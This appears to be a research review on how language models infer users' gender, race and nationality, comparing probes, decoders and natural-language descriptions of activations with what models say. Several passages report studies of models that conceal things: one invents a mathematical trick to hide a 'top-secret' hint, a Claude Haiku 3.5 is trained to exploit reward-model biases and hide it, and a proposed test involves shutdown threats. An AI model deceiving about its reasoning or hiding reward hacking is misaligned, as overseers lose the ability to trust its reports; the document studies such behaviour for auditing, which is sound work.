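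Some wrong inferences come from attaching a cue to the wrong person rather than from a stereotype. In "My husband and I", the stereotype and the facts both point to a woman, but the probe moves towards a man because it applies the word "husband" to the user. The same mistake could happen with nationality. In "My Brazilian landlord wants a deposit", a probe or model that confuses the two people would move its estimate of the tenant towards Brazil. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained their probes on prompts with contrasting third parties to prevent this confusion, and a nationality probe would need similar examples.

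### The default user

Another reader asked whether the strong male default came from the probe rather than the model. The author replied that the probe was trained on equal numbers of men and women, so it should not lean either way. But a probe trained on a balanced set of long role-played conversations can still classify a short neutral message as male, because such a message is unlike anything in its training data.

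In another, more useful check, the author asked the model directly for the user's gender after one neutral message, and it answered male 78% of the time. The probe chose male 85% of the time in further tests. Since both favor male, at least part of the default probably comes from the model rather than the probe.

Tonneau and colleagues found a comparable default for race when they had three models classify users as Black, White or unknown. Without any cue, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B chose White for nearly every prompt, while GPT-5.2 usually chose unknown. Cues meant to signal a Black user often failed to override the default. Llama answered "Black" only 14.5% of the time when the cue was African American English, 4.7% to 11.2% when it was a first name (depending on the list of names), and less than 2% when it was an earlier conversation. With an explicit label, it answered "Black" 99.4% of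 the time.

This can be consistent with the near-perfect AUC scores that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes reached for race from surnames. The studies used different names and models, but the gap could appear even with the same ones, because AUC only measures whether one group's readings are higher than the other's. If every Black-associated surname gave a 20% probability of a Black user and every White-associated surname gave 5%, the AUC would be a perfect 1, yet a model that named the more likely group would answer "White" every time.

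Models seem to assume the United States when a prompt doesn't name a country. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 9,261 everyday situations based on customs in 75 countries. One situation is about what a host should do with a wrapped present. In Indonesia, the host would usually set it aside to open later. They compared the models' activations at the start of the answer with and without the country's name in the prompt. Naming the United States changed the activations least in all three models.

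That alone could have other causes, such as how often the words "United States" appear in training text. But the answers had the same bias. When no country was named, they matched the customs of the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand more often than those of other countries, by 22 to 26 percentage points. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. Naming a country also tended to improve the match more if its name changed the activation more.

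This default concerns where the situation takes place, which may not be the user's own country. A nationality probe that outputs "American" for every neutral message may be detecting this assumed setting rather than the user's inferred nationality. Testing it on messages from people who say they live in Jakarta and are planning a party in Ohio would help distinguish the two.

### When is such an inference sound?

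An inference from a cue is sound if it reflects both how strongly the cue indicates a group and how common that group is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that native Russian speakers write 2% of the English messages a chat model receives, and that they are five times as likely as other users to mention vodka. Out of 100,000 messages, 2,000 come from Russian speakers. If ten of those mention vodka, so do 98 of the other 98,000. Only ten of the 108 messages that mention vodka, or about 9%, then come from Russian speakers.

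Bayes' rule gives the same result:

(0.02 / 0.98) × 5 ≈ 0.10, which is a probability of about 9%

A mention of vodka raises the probability that the user speaks Russian more than fourfold, but a model that answered every such message in Russian would still choose the wrong language at least nine times out of ten. For the probability to reach even 80%, vodka would have to be 196 times as likely to appear in a Russian speaker's message as in anyone else's.

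Several weak cues can add up. A second independent cue of the same strength would raise the probability to about 34%, and a third to about 72%. But independence is a strict requirement. A missing "a" and a missing "the" reflect the same habit, so counting them as two cues would exaggerate the evidence.

Economists have used this ratio to explain stereotypes in people. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, call a trait representative of a group when it is much more common there than in a comparison group:

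R = P(trait | group) / P(trait | comparison group)

In their theory, traits with a high R come to mind first, so people overestimate how common they are. Red hair is more common among the Irish than elsewhere, but only about 10% of Irish people have it. Floridians have a reputation for being elderly, but only about 17% are. Both stereotypes contain what the researchers call a kernel of truth, because the groups do differ.

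Bayes' rule uses the same ratio when a model reasons from a trait to a group. The error here is to take a high R as the answer and ignore the share of users who belong to the group. A probe can introduce this error by itself. If it was trained on equal numbers of Russian speakers and others, it would start from 50%, and a mention of vodka would raise its estimate to 83%, which is correct for that mix. If only 2% of users speak Russian, the estimate should be 9%. Researchers could correct for the difference by subtracting about 3.9 from the probe's sum before converting it into a probability, but they would need to know the real share.

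That share depends on who wrote the messages. Hu and colleagues trace the link between "White" and Russia in their race probes to the clinical notes, where Russian was the most common language among White patients. The association was reasonable for those records but would mislead almost anywhere else.

Data on real emoji use allow a rough check of the inference. *Through a Gender Lens* (2017) reports that women who used Android phones put an emoji in 7.96% of their messages and men in 7.02%. The ratio is 1.13, so a single emoji should raise the estimated probability that a user is female from 50% to about 53%. The average shift in the minimal-pair study would raise it to about 65%. Habits are more informative than single messages. In the 2017 data, 43.9% of the women used emojis in more than 5% of their messages, compared with 29.2% of the men.

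These were mostly messages between people, sent several years before chat models became popular, so the true ratio for requests to a chatbot may differ. Still, it would have to be much higher to justify how much the probe's estimate shifted. The probe also gave explicit evidence too little weight. "Mum of three" changed the odds by a factor of about 16, when it should have made it almost certain that the user was a woman. Giving an emoji too much weight and a plain statement too little is close to what people usually mean by stereotyping, although the fault may lie in the probe rather than the model.

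### Stereotypes about countries

A model may use one stereotype to infer a user's country from a cue, as in the vodka example, and another to infer the user's character from that country. The second inference is less reliable when based on nationality than on some other group traits. Snefjella, Schmidtke and Kuperman (2018), in *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, note that stereotypes about age and gender often match measured personality differences. People agree just as much about national stereotypes, but these show little such match. For example, Canadians and Americans both tend to think Canadians are friendlier, but personality questionnaires show no reliable difference.

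The researchers looked for another source of these beliefs in 40 million tweets. They picked out the words and emojis most typical of each country and asked people to judge the personality of someone who used them. The resulting profiles closely resembled the stereotypes of Canadians and Americans. This suggests how a language model could acquire the stereotypes even from text that never discusses national character, though it does not prove that the language caused them. A model that learned from such tweets might represent Canadian users as more agreeable because of how Canadians write.

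Activations contain some accurate information about countries. Arif and colleagues compared distances between countries in the models' activations with distances in the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. The two correlated at 0.28 to 0.52 across 43 countries. These correlations are modest and don't show how much of the rest is stereotype.

A model's answers could match a country's survey results and still reflect a stereotype. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), which examines using models to simulate survey respondents, explains that a country's name can move answers towards its people's measured attitudes or towards what others say about them. Where the two agree, the results look the same. The paper also cites earlier work in which models assigned a nationality rated Western Europe more favourably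 than Eastern Europe, Latin America and Africa.

A model's refusal to judge a country is weak evidence that it holds no judgement about it. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found that judgements aligned models decline to give can still be decoded from their activations.

None of these results on countries shows that a model applies a national stereotype to a user whose nationality it has inferred. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's design could be adapted to test this. Researchers would train one set of probes on users who state their citizenship and another on users who describe themselves as friendly, wealthy or punctual. They would then apply both sets to messages with a single cue, such as British spelling, a foreign currency or a missing article. If the cue shifted the readings from both sets, but human readers could infer nothing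 about those traits from it, the model would probably be adding a stereotype to its guess about the country.

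## Does the model say what its activations hold?

Language models often do not say what their activations hold. If a user asks a chat model "What is my race?", it will usually decline to guess, even when a probe on its activations gives a clear answer. Researchers can easily produce this gap between a model's activations and its statements, but the gap is hard to interpret because what the model says depends partly on how they ask.

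### Getting the model to commit itself

If a user asks "Where do you think I'm from?" at the end of a conversation, the model may refuse, hedge or list several countries, none of which shows whether it favoured one country over the others. A multiple-choice question avoids this problem. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used that format to ask three open models about 13 attributes of the user, including the user's continent. Models tend to favour certain answer positions, so the researchers removed this bias by rotating the options until each continent had appeared at each letter and averaging the probabilities. But a model that must pick one of six continents will pick one even if nothing in the conversation points to any of them.

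Any follow-up question may also prompt an inference the model had not yet made, and it can bias the answer. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research organisation Transluce, when Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1 read real conversations and then write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman.

Indirect questions ask for something that depends on the attribute. If the user asks where to renew a driving licence and the reply names an office in Tokyo, the model has assumed that the user lives in Japan. Choi and colleagues call this the model's "revealed belief". Such questions are less likely to trigger a refusal, but they reveal the model's inference only if the model uses it in the reply. Advice to check the local authority's website would not show which country, if any, the model had assumed.

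In a test from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the user shares a personal fact and asks for an invented Wikipedia infobox about themselves. The researchers write the start of the model's reply so that the model must fill in a field such as country of origin. They can then trace where the answer came from, but the model might never have mentioned a country on its own.

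The choice of method may affect which default user researchers find. Choi and colleagues found that Llama-3.1 assumed the United States when nothing indicated a country. Holmov and colleagues averaged the same model's user representations over many conversations, read the average with probes trained on the multiple-choice answers, and found a European user. The two studies used different conversations and different questions, and either could explain the contrast.

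If no nationality appears in a model's visible reasoning, that is weak evidence that the model didn't infer one. Holmov and colleagues cite a 2026 Transluce study in which leading models changed their behaviour to suit an inferred identity but rarely mentioned it.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives a broader reason to doubt what models report about themselves. Models' answers to abstract questions about their own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.04 with their measured behaviour, while a prediction based only on how other models behaved reached 0.53. This result applies only loosely here, because describing one's own habits differs from guessing a user's country.

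Probes and decoders avoid questioning the model, but they train on the right answers, which can exaggerate the gap between the information in the activations and the model's own answers. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, had Mistral-7B predict how American demographic groups would answer survey questions. A probe on a single attention head came 21% to 31% closer to the real responses than the model's own answers did. But the probe had trained on real responses from other groups, so it could learn how people answer on average. It recovered almost nothing about how the groups ranked on individual questions.

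### Miso soup and a guess about race

*Reading Between the Prompts* compares several of these methods on the same conversations. In Chen and colleagues' role-played data, a user's group and the stereotypes about it appeared together. The later study uses 14,000 conversations built from templates to separate the two.

A simulated user first introduced themselves, with or without stating an age group, gender, race or socioeconomic status. In six further rounds, the user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. A typical message began "I often eat miso soup, it's my favorite food." Some conversations used neutral items such as bread, others used items stereotypically associated with one group, and a third kind used items that fitted a different group from the one the user had stated.

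The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B at four points in each conversation. To read the model's internal guess, they inserted the sentence "I think the race of this user is" and applied a probe trained on the introductions. They also measured the surprisal of each group g:

surprisal(g) = −ln p(g | conversation and inserted sentence)

The group with the lowest surprisal is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability of coming next. To see what the models would state, the researchers used the direct question "What is my race?" and five indirect prompts, such as a request for a story about a festival from the user's culture. They kept all these additions out of the conversation history so that none could affect later rounds.

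When users stated their group and then discussed neutral subjects, the models mostly retained that information. Llama's probes stayed above 90% accuracy to the end of the conversation, while OLMo's fell to 67% for age. The models' answers revealed less than their activations. On indirect questions where age mattered, Gemma mentioned only the correct age group about 38% of the time, no group about 56% of the time, and a single wrong group 0.4% of the time.

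The gap was much wider when the user's interests were the only clue to a group. When asked directly, no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. But Gemma's probe read "Asian" in 98.8% of cases after conversations about stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama's probe, the rate rose from zero to 24.6%. Models sometimes revealed the guess when asked indirectly. For example, Llama included Korean street food and K-pop in the user's festival story.

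The 98.8% figure needs some caution because the inserted sentence may have prompted the inference, and miso soup is associated with Asia regardless of who eats it. In neutral conversations, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" without any cue, which suggests the probes were unreliable on text so unlike the introductions they were trained on. Llama's festival story is useful because it doesn't depend on a probe.

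Holmov and colleagues tested how well such probes transfer. Probes trained on messages that began with an explicit cue reached a macro F1 of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar messages but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 there. The "correct" label for each natural conversation was the model's own answer to a forced multiple-choice question, so the low scores reflect mismatches between the probes' predictions and the model's stated answers. The test can't show which was closer to the model's internal guess, because the stated answer is counted as correct by definition.

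### When the user has stated another identity

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, a user's stated identity weakened the effect of stereotypes but did not always override it. Gemma's probes predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one for non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. In those cases, they predicted the stereotyped group 56.4% to 74.2% of the time and the stated group 23.9% to 39.3% of the time. Gender stereotypes affected all three models, and Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

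Direct answers still rarely named the stereotyped group. But when the topics suggested another race, Gemma became less likely to mention the race the user had given. It also mentioned the stereotyped gender 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often in answers to indirect questions.

The researchers then steered the models back towards the stated group, using the probe's weights as the steering direction. By the end, the stated group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations. For many groups, this was true of every conversation.

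That measure may overstate how much steering changes the model's inference about the user, because the added direction could just make the word "female" more likely. The direction does seem to promote the word itself, since strong enough steering reduced the reply to the group's name alone. Steering also made the models mention the stated group more often when they answered indirect questions, which is better evidence of a changed inference.

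Steering towards "no information" improved surprisal for some attributes, but the models generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in their answers to indirect questions. This failure would be a problem for nationality, since many users never state theirs and so provide no group to steer towards. One possible reason the steering failed is that the probe learned "no information" from bland introductions, so adding that direction may make the activations more like those from a bland introduction without removing the stereotype.

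### A decoder trained on the model's behaviour

Probe labels usually describe the user, but the model's guess about the user may be wrong. Choi and colleagues therefore trained a decoder to predict the model's revealed beliefs instead, using the question-answering method of Pan and colleagues.

For training data, they built a set of prompts called SynthSys, which covers 80 attributes. A system prompt, which the user doesn't see, gives or hints at a fact such as that the user lives in Europe. The user then asks something to which that fact matters. The researchers sampled the model's replies, and GPT-4.1-mini judged which value of the attribute each reply assumed. They kept an example only if the intended value a was the most likely one and also passed a second test:

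p(a) > p_baseline(a) + 0.01

The baseline is the probability of that value without the system prompt, so a default assumption that the user is American could not be mistaken for a response to the hint. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 79,000 of 399,000 examples remained after filtering. The decoder received activations only from the user's message, so it could not read the system prompt directly.

The researchers then tested the decoder on SelfDescribe, a set of 4,000 first-person descriptions that hint at gender, religion, occupation or one of 62 countries, and on the real conversations in PRISM. Asking the model worked well for many attributes. On country, occupation and religion in SelfDescribe, asking it an open question worked better than using decoders trained without six of the attributes, including religious affiliation and geographic region.

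For gender in PRISM, the decoder matched the gender users had reported in 61% of cases, compared with 56% for asking the model. It matched the model's revealed belief in 73% of cases, more often than a probe trained on users' reported genders did. So a probe trained on facts about users can be a worse guide to the model's guesses than a decoder trained on the model's behaviour.

Five percentage points is a small margin, though, and the researchers kept only conversations in which two requests, for a Wikipedia infobox and an obituary, revealed the same gender. For any other attribute, or for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, they could not find requests free of heavy bias.

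For that larger model, the researchers compared the answers with users' reported genders. The decoder scored 0.47, an open question 0.26 and a multiple-choice question 0.06. Guessing randomly between "male" and "female" would be right about half the time, so ignorance cannot explain the 0.06, and the model must have avoided the common answers, perhaps by choosing "non-binary". The decoder did no better than random guessing, so this comparison mostly shows how badly direct questions can fail. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable, but two models are little evidence of a trend.

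They also tested whether the information the decoder found affects the model's behaviour. In one test, they adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder's answer changed, for example from one country to another, then put the edited activations back into the model. With a decoder that read every layer, the model's output usually changed to match. A decoder that read only layer 15 identified attributes about as well, but edits that changed its answer had much less effect on the model's output.

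In the other test, the researchers traced which neurons contributed to the model's answers about country and selected 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They strengthened one country's set while the model processed a description of someone from another country. The model became more likely to enter the target country in the infobox, and the decoder's answer shifted the same way, although the decoder had never trained on such edits.

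This is good evidence against text inversion. The user's words stayed the same while the decoder's answer changed, so the decoder must have responded to something in the activations beyond the text it could recover from them. But strengthening neurons for France may add the general concept of France to the activations, so the test doesn't show that the decoder can tell a French user from a French topic.

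### Sixteen concepts per token

A decoder's answer comes without evidence that a person could inspect. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, addressed this by adding an encoder that reduces each activation a to a few concepts from a learned set of 32,768:

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b_enc)

The encoder scores every concept, TopK sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero, and W_emb converts the remaining scores into a vector for the decoder. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

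The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder together to predict web text. They then trained the decoder on 78 of the SynthSys attributes and tested it on the other two, gender and age. When the first stage used at least 36 million tokens, the decoder was about as accurate as one that received the full activations. Replacing the encoder with a fixed sparse autoencoder gave poor results.

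The concepts are not always easy to interpret. In one example, the system prompt identified the user as a woman, and the relevant concepts included words such as "girl" and "she". In another, the system prompt hinted that the user was a man, and the concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis", so anyone checking a reading of "male" would have to accept two first names as evidence. The system prompt supplied the attribute in both examples, so the test shows that the decoder can recover information given to the model, which is easier than detecting what the model inferred from a user's writing.

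### Naming a country on request

Models can reveal much more when asked to make a prediction about someone else. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* prompted Llama-3.3-70B to act as "an expert demographic predictor" for 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The model's weighted F1 for country of residence was 0.86, compared with 0.52 for a conventional classifier and 0.26 for always naming the largest group.

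The researchers also tried Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller model that almost never named a stereotyped group when users in *Reading Between the Prompts* asked about themselves. In the role of a demographic predictor, it named the right country for 68 of 100 sampled users. The change of role probably helped, though country is also less sensitive than race and the histories were much longer.

The 70-billion-parameter model missed about a quarter of the Nigerian users and half of the Pakistani ones, but it was almost always right when it did name either country. In one run, 113 of the 124 answers outside the four countries were the United States or Britain. Judging by the scores for India, the model also wrongly placed about 60 users from the other three countries there, many of them probably Pakistani.

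The model had to write two or three sentences of reasoning before each answer, and the researchers examined 600 of these rationales across country, gender and age. In the rationales about country, the model took technical skill as a sign that the user lived in the West, and fluent English without local slang or currency as a sign that they lived in the United States. Brazilian users were partly protected from these assumptions because Portuguese was a strong clue to their country.

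These rationales reveal the stereotypes, but the model wrote them because the prompt required a justification, so they don't show whether it would mention a country in its reasoning during an ordinary chat. The researchers also didn't examine the model's activations, which may have represented a Pakistani user's country even when the model answered "United States". To help find out, researchers could train a probe to distinguish users from the four countries, then apply it to those the model called American.

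### Four combinations

The table sorts documented cases by whether an attribute is detected in the activations and whether the model states it. The lower row refers to activations from the conversation before anyone asks about the attribute.

| | The model states it | The model does not state it |
|---|---|---|
| A reading finds it | Llama 3.1 8B, after a user gives their age group and discusses neutral subjects (*Reading Between the Prompts*) | Gemma 2 9B, after stereotypically Asian topics: the probe reads "Asian" in 98.8% of cases, but direct answers name the group at most 2% of the time (*Reading Between the Prompts*) |
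| No reading finds it | No confirmed case. The closest is Llama-3.1, which made the user a woman in almost every story (Choi and colleagues) | OLMo 2 7B, after neutral subjects and no stated identity: the probe reads "no information" and the answers tend to name no group (*Reading Between the Prompts*) |

The lower left cell is the hardest to fill. The stories suggest that the request itself supplied the gender, but nobody has shown that the earlier activations lacked it. A probe can miss information that is present if it is applied in the wrong place or built to detect the wrong pattern.

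None of the cases in the table involves nationality. Claude's Russian reply comes close to the upper right cell. Descriptions of Claude's activations mentioned Russian well before the reply, and the reply showed the inference without stating it. Qwen3-8B's results on the English essays fit the table less neatly, because the model often named the wrong native language when its activations apparently supported a better answer.

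### Why would a model leave it out?

A model may often leave out a user's nationality because it is irrelevant to the request, as it is when someone asks for bread recipes. A researcher can test this by asking a question to which nationality matters. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, and the model gives the rate for the euro. If the country affects the answer as soon as it is useful, the model probably left it out earlier because it was irrelevant.

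Users who have stated the attribute provide a useful control. Gemma usually left age out of its indirect answers even when the user had stated it, so reluctance to reveal a guess can't explain those omissions.

Developers may also have trained the model to decline to answer. In that case, whether it answers should depend on how sensitive the attribute is and how the question is worded, even when the evidence is equally strong. Choi and colleagues' finding that direct questions tended to work less well for gender than for other attributes fits this pattern. So does GPT-5's behavior when asked to choose a job for users who had stated their gender. It mostly refused, and missing information can't explain those refusals. A stronger test would run the same conversations through a model before and after safety training. If the probe readings stayed the same and only the answers changed, the training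 would have taught the model to decline without removing the inference.

Holmov and colleagues warn that training a model not to state a judgement about the user may not stop the judgement from influencing its answers, and may make the judgement harder to find.

Concealment is a stronger claim, because it means the model hides an inference to avoid some consequence of revealing it. An experiment by Huang and colleagues looks like an example. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for very large prime numbers, such as the 9,973rd, and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". The model used the hint, but when asked whether it had taken any shortcuts, it tended to make up a clever mathematical trick. Decoders that read its activations were much more likely to reveal the hint.

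Even here, other explanations remain. Calling the hint top secret may have worked as an instruction not to mention it. A model that can't report how it reached an answer might also make up a plausible method without hiding anything. Repeating the test with the same hint but no mention of secrecy would help separate these possibilities.

A similar experiment could test whether a model conceals what it has inferred about a user's nationality. The user's messages would stay the same, but the system prompt would vary. One prompt would say that users welcome guesses about their country, another would say that any such guess will lead the operator to shut the assistant down, and a third would simply forbid guesses, to show how the model behaves when following an instruction. Suppose probes found the same country in all three conditions. If the model denied having any idea only when guesses were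 forbidden or would lead to a shutdown, a researcher would still have to distinguish concealment from obedience, for example by checking whether the denials continued after the user asked for an honest answer and the system prompt allowed one. If the model gave the same refusal in every condition, a trained habit would be the simpler explanation.

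## At which layer and token does the information appear?

Most studies read a model's activations at only a few layers and tokens, so a researcher who finds no sign of nationality may have looked at the wrong ones. The choice of token also limits what researchers can claim, because an activation taken after a cue can't show what the model had inferred before it.

### Most readable in the middle, most influential at the end

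In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) measured where stereotype-related information is easiest to read and where it most affects the answer. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B the same questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. The questions were about people in short stories, not the user, and covered six subjects, including age, gender identity and socioeconomic status, but not nationality.

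In one story, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab on a phone, and an added sentence makes clear that the grandson is struggling with the app. The model must then choose who was not comfortable using the phone. The correct answer is "grandson", but "grandfather" fits a stereotype about older people.

For the first measurement, the researchers added either the correct or the stereotyped answer to the end of the text. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the whole sequence and trained a probe to tell the two versions apart. Macro-F1 peaked at 0.845 at layer 15 of 32 in Llama, and at about 0.9 between layers 21 and 23 in Qwen and Gemma. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored close to 0.5. Penalising large probe weights more heavily lowered the scores but didn't move the peak, so its location probably doesn't depend on how flexible the probe is. The researchers don't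 report how well a classifier does from the text alone, so some of the accuracy may come from the wording of the answers.

The second measurement was attribution patching, a quick estimate of what activation patching would do. It needs a "clean" input that should lead to the correct answer and a "corrupted" one that should lead to the stereotyped answer. In one comparison, the clean input included the sentence about the struggling grandson and the corrupted input left it out. The researchers scored the corrupted run by the margin m, which is the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the strongest competitor. The attribution of layer ℓ is then

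Attr(ℓ) ≈ ∇m · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

Here a_clean and a_corrupted are the activations at that layer in the two runs. The gradient ∇m lists how fast the margin would change with each number in the corrupted activation. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the first 0.5 higher and the second 1 lower in the clean run than in the corrupted run, and the gradient was (0.4, −0.2). The attribution would be 0.4 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × (−1) = 0.4, so copying in the clean activation should move the margin 0.4 towards the correct answer.

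One backward pass gives the gradient for every layer, so the method takes little compute. But it assumes that the margin changes in a straight line between the two activations, which becomes less accurate the further apart they are.

In all three models, attribution was largest at the final layer. Llama's average absolute attribution was 0.394 there, compared with 0.237 across all layers. The probe peaked earlier than attribution did, by 53% of the model's depth in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen.

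Part of this gap is unsurprising. Anything that affects the answer must pass through the final layer, so a peak there is weak evidence of where the model determined its answer. The two curves also track different contrasts, since the probe distinguished between two answers already in the text, while the attribution test measured how evidence in the story changed the answer the model was about to give.

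### A peak is not an onset

Tumurchuluun and colleagues point out that a signal can begin long before it is strongest, so the peaks can't show that these models recognise a stereotype in the middle layers but use it only at the end.

In all three models, the probes began to outperform the shuffled-label controls at around layer 8. Attribution became detectable at around layer 11 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen and Gemma. The gap between these starting points is only about three layers in Llama and nine in Qwen and Gemma. In every model, the information began to affect the answer before probe performance peaked.

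The first layer at which a probe beats chance depends on how much data the researcher has. A probe trained on ten times as many examples might beat chance several layers earlier in the same model. The layer where accuracy peaks is easier to reproduce, which may be why studies usually report it.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to find features that responded differently to stereotyped and other answers. They removed these features one at a time and measured bias on a separate test. Some removals reduced bias and others increased it, and a feature's layer barely predicted which. Only 6% to 18% of the features had similar effects across languages, and none had similar effects across the social categories.

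In one set of autoencoders for Llama, the share of features that matched a word in the output vocabulary rose from 4.8% at layer 11 to 74.7% at layer 31. A reading from a late layer may therefore reflect a word that the model is about to write. A reading of "Russian" in a late layer is thus weaker evidence that the model has inferred the user's nationality than the same reading in an earlier layer. The pattern was far weaker in the autoencoders trained on many languages, so it may come partly from the autoencoders themselves.

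### One model, read at two depths

The choice of layer can decide whether an audit succeeds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Those researchers first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study supposedly listed 52 biases that all reward models share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

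An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the Oxford study, even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?" Descriptions from NLAs trained on layers two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but did not mention reward models. An auditor with only the later-layer NLAs would have learned about the model's biases but not the idea that connected them.

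The researchers knew which layers to examine because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the midpoint and none at later layers. No comparable finding exists for nationality. For the message about the sleeping mother, the NLA descriptions that mentioned Russian came from a layer two-thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.6. An NLA at another layer might have described the writer more clearly or not mentioned Russian at all.

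Layer choice also affected an attempt to change the model's plans. In the rhyming-couplet experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, rebuilt an activation from it, and replaced the entire original activation with the rebuilt one. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but in Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

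An NLA's descriptions are sometimes more informative at a layer it wasn't trained on. Bazzani and Mossing trained theirs on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, then applied it to copies of Qwen that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a word secret. For six of the words, the descriptions revealed the secret more reliably when the activation came from an early layer. When Bazzani and Mossing added a concept to the model at layer 12, descriptions mentioned it more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24.

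This was one reason they built the version that receives layers 8 to 35 at once. It detected these early signals better than the standard NLA and did about as well or better on the other tests. But its training still rewarded it only for rebuilding layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that it may therefore leave out useful information from other layers if it doesn't help rebuild layer 24.

### There is no best layer for everything

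Other tools for describing activations also tend to work best in the middle or later layers, but the best depth varies between studies. *Activation Oracles* trained its oracles on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through a model. They also worked well at 33% and 66%, but much worse at 0% and 10%. On tests where a model hid something, including one about gender, they did better at 50% than at 75%. A follow-up, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), found that the best single layer was 62% of the way through, and that giving the oracle five neighbouring layers improved results further.

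A later layer worked best for a different task. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trained one language model to answer questions about texts using another model's activations. The paper compared six layers of Qwen3-4B, from layer 3 to layer 33, and layer 27 scored highest on two measures of overlap with the correct answer. The advantage was small, and the test measured how well the tool recovered facts stated in the text, which is closer to text inversion than to finding an unstated inference.

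The useful range also varies between models. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) includes a test at every layer, in which oracles had to identify a hidden word. In Qwen3-8B, they succeeded from layer 9 to layer 32. In Gemma-2-9B, the useful range ran only from about 24% to 50% of the depth, and accuracy fell in the second half of the model. In Qwen3.6-27B, only one of the three depths used in training, the layer at 75%, was in the useful range. Reading only at two-thirds depth, the usual choice for NLAs, would have missed Gemma's range. Within the useful range, the exact layer mattered much less. For each model, the best of the three training depths came within five percentage points of the best layer overall.

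The layer where a signal peaks can also depend on how directly the text expresses it. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes distinguished wording associated with men from wording associated with women. Their accuracy was already 96% at layer 1, peaked at 99% at layer 5, and stayed above 96% up to layer 28. A model can represent this difference without inferring much about the writer, because the difference is in the choice of words. Probes for the gender of the name at the end of the message were much less accurate, peaking at 72%. One possible reason is that the researchers averaged activations over all tokens, and a name takes up only one or two.

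Jackson and colleagues' nationality probe performed best at layer 18 of 35. Among the tokens with the strongest signal, differences in subject vocabulary peaked at earlier layers than differences in sentence structure. The nationality signal in this experiment may therefore consist of several signals at different layers.

For real users, the demographic probes of Neplenbroek and colleagues scored too low to locate a peak with any confidence.

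### Five places to read

At the last token of a message, even the first layer's attention module can draw on every word the user has written. A claim that a model inferred something before a cue therefore depends on the token position where the information appears, not on how early the layer is.

| Source of the activation | What it can reflect | What "before" can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each token in turn | The text up to that token | Before any cue that comes later |
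| Last token of the user's message | The whole message | Before the reply |
| Marker that opens the reply | The whole message and preparation for the reply | Before the first output token |
| Average over the user's message | All of its tokens, including those after the cue | Before the reply, but not before a cue in the message |
| Question added after the message | The message and the question | Nothing about the original message, because the question may have prompted the inference |

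Researchers often study activations at the tokens between the user's message and the reply, because by then the model has processed the entire message and is about to answer. *Many Are My Names* (2026) cites earlier work in which the activation just before the first output token predicted the emotion the model then expressed. This position is therefore useful for predicting a reply, but it also makes it harder to separate a belief about the user from a plan for the answer, which was the difficulty with Claude's Russian.

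This boundary consists of several tokens, and the best one to probe can differ between models. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compares probes for a model's own preferences at three of them: the marker that closes the user's turn, the token that names the assistant, and the last token before the reply. The first worked best for Gemma-3-27B and the last for Qwen-3.5-122B, but the difference was small because the probes pointed in nearly the same direction at all three positions. In Gemma, probes that used activations averaged over the task text did noticeably worse.

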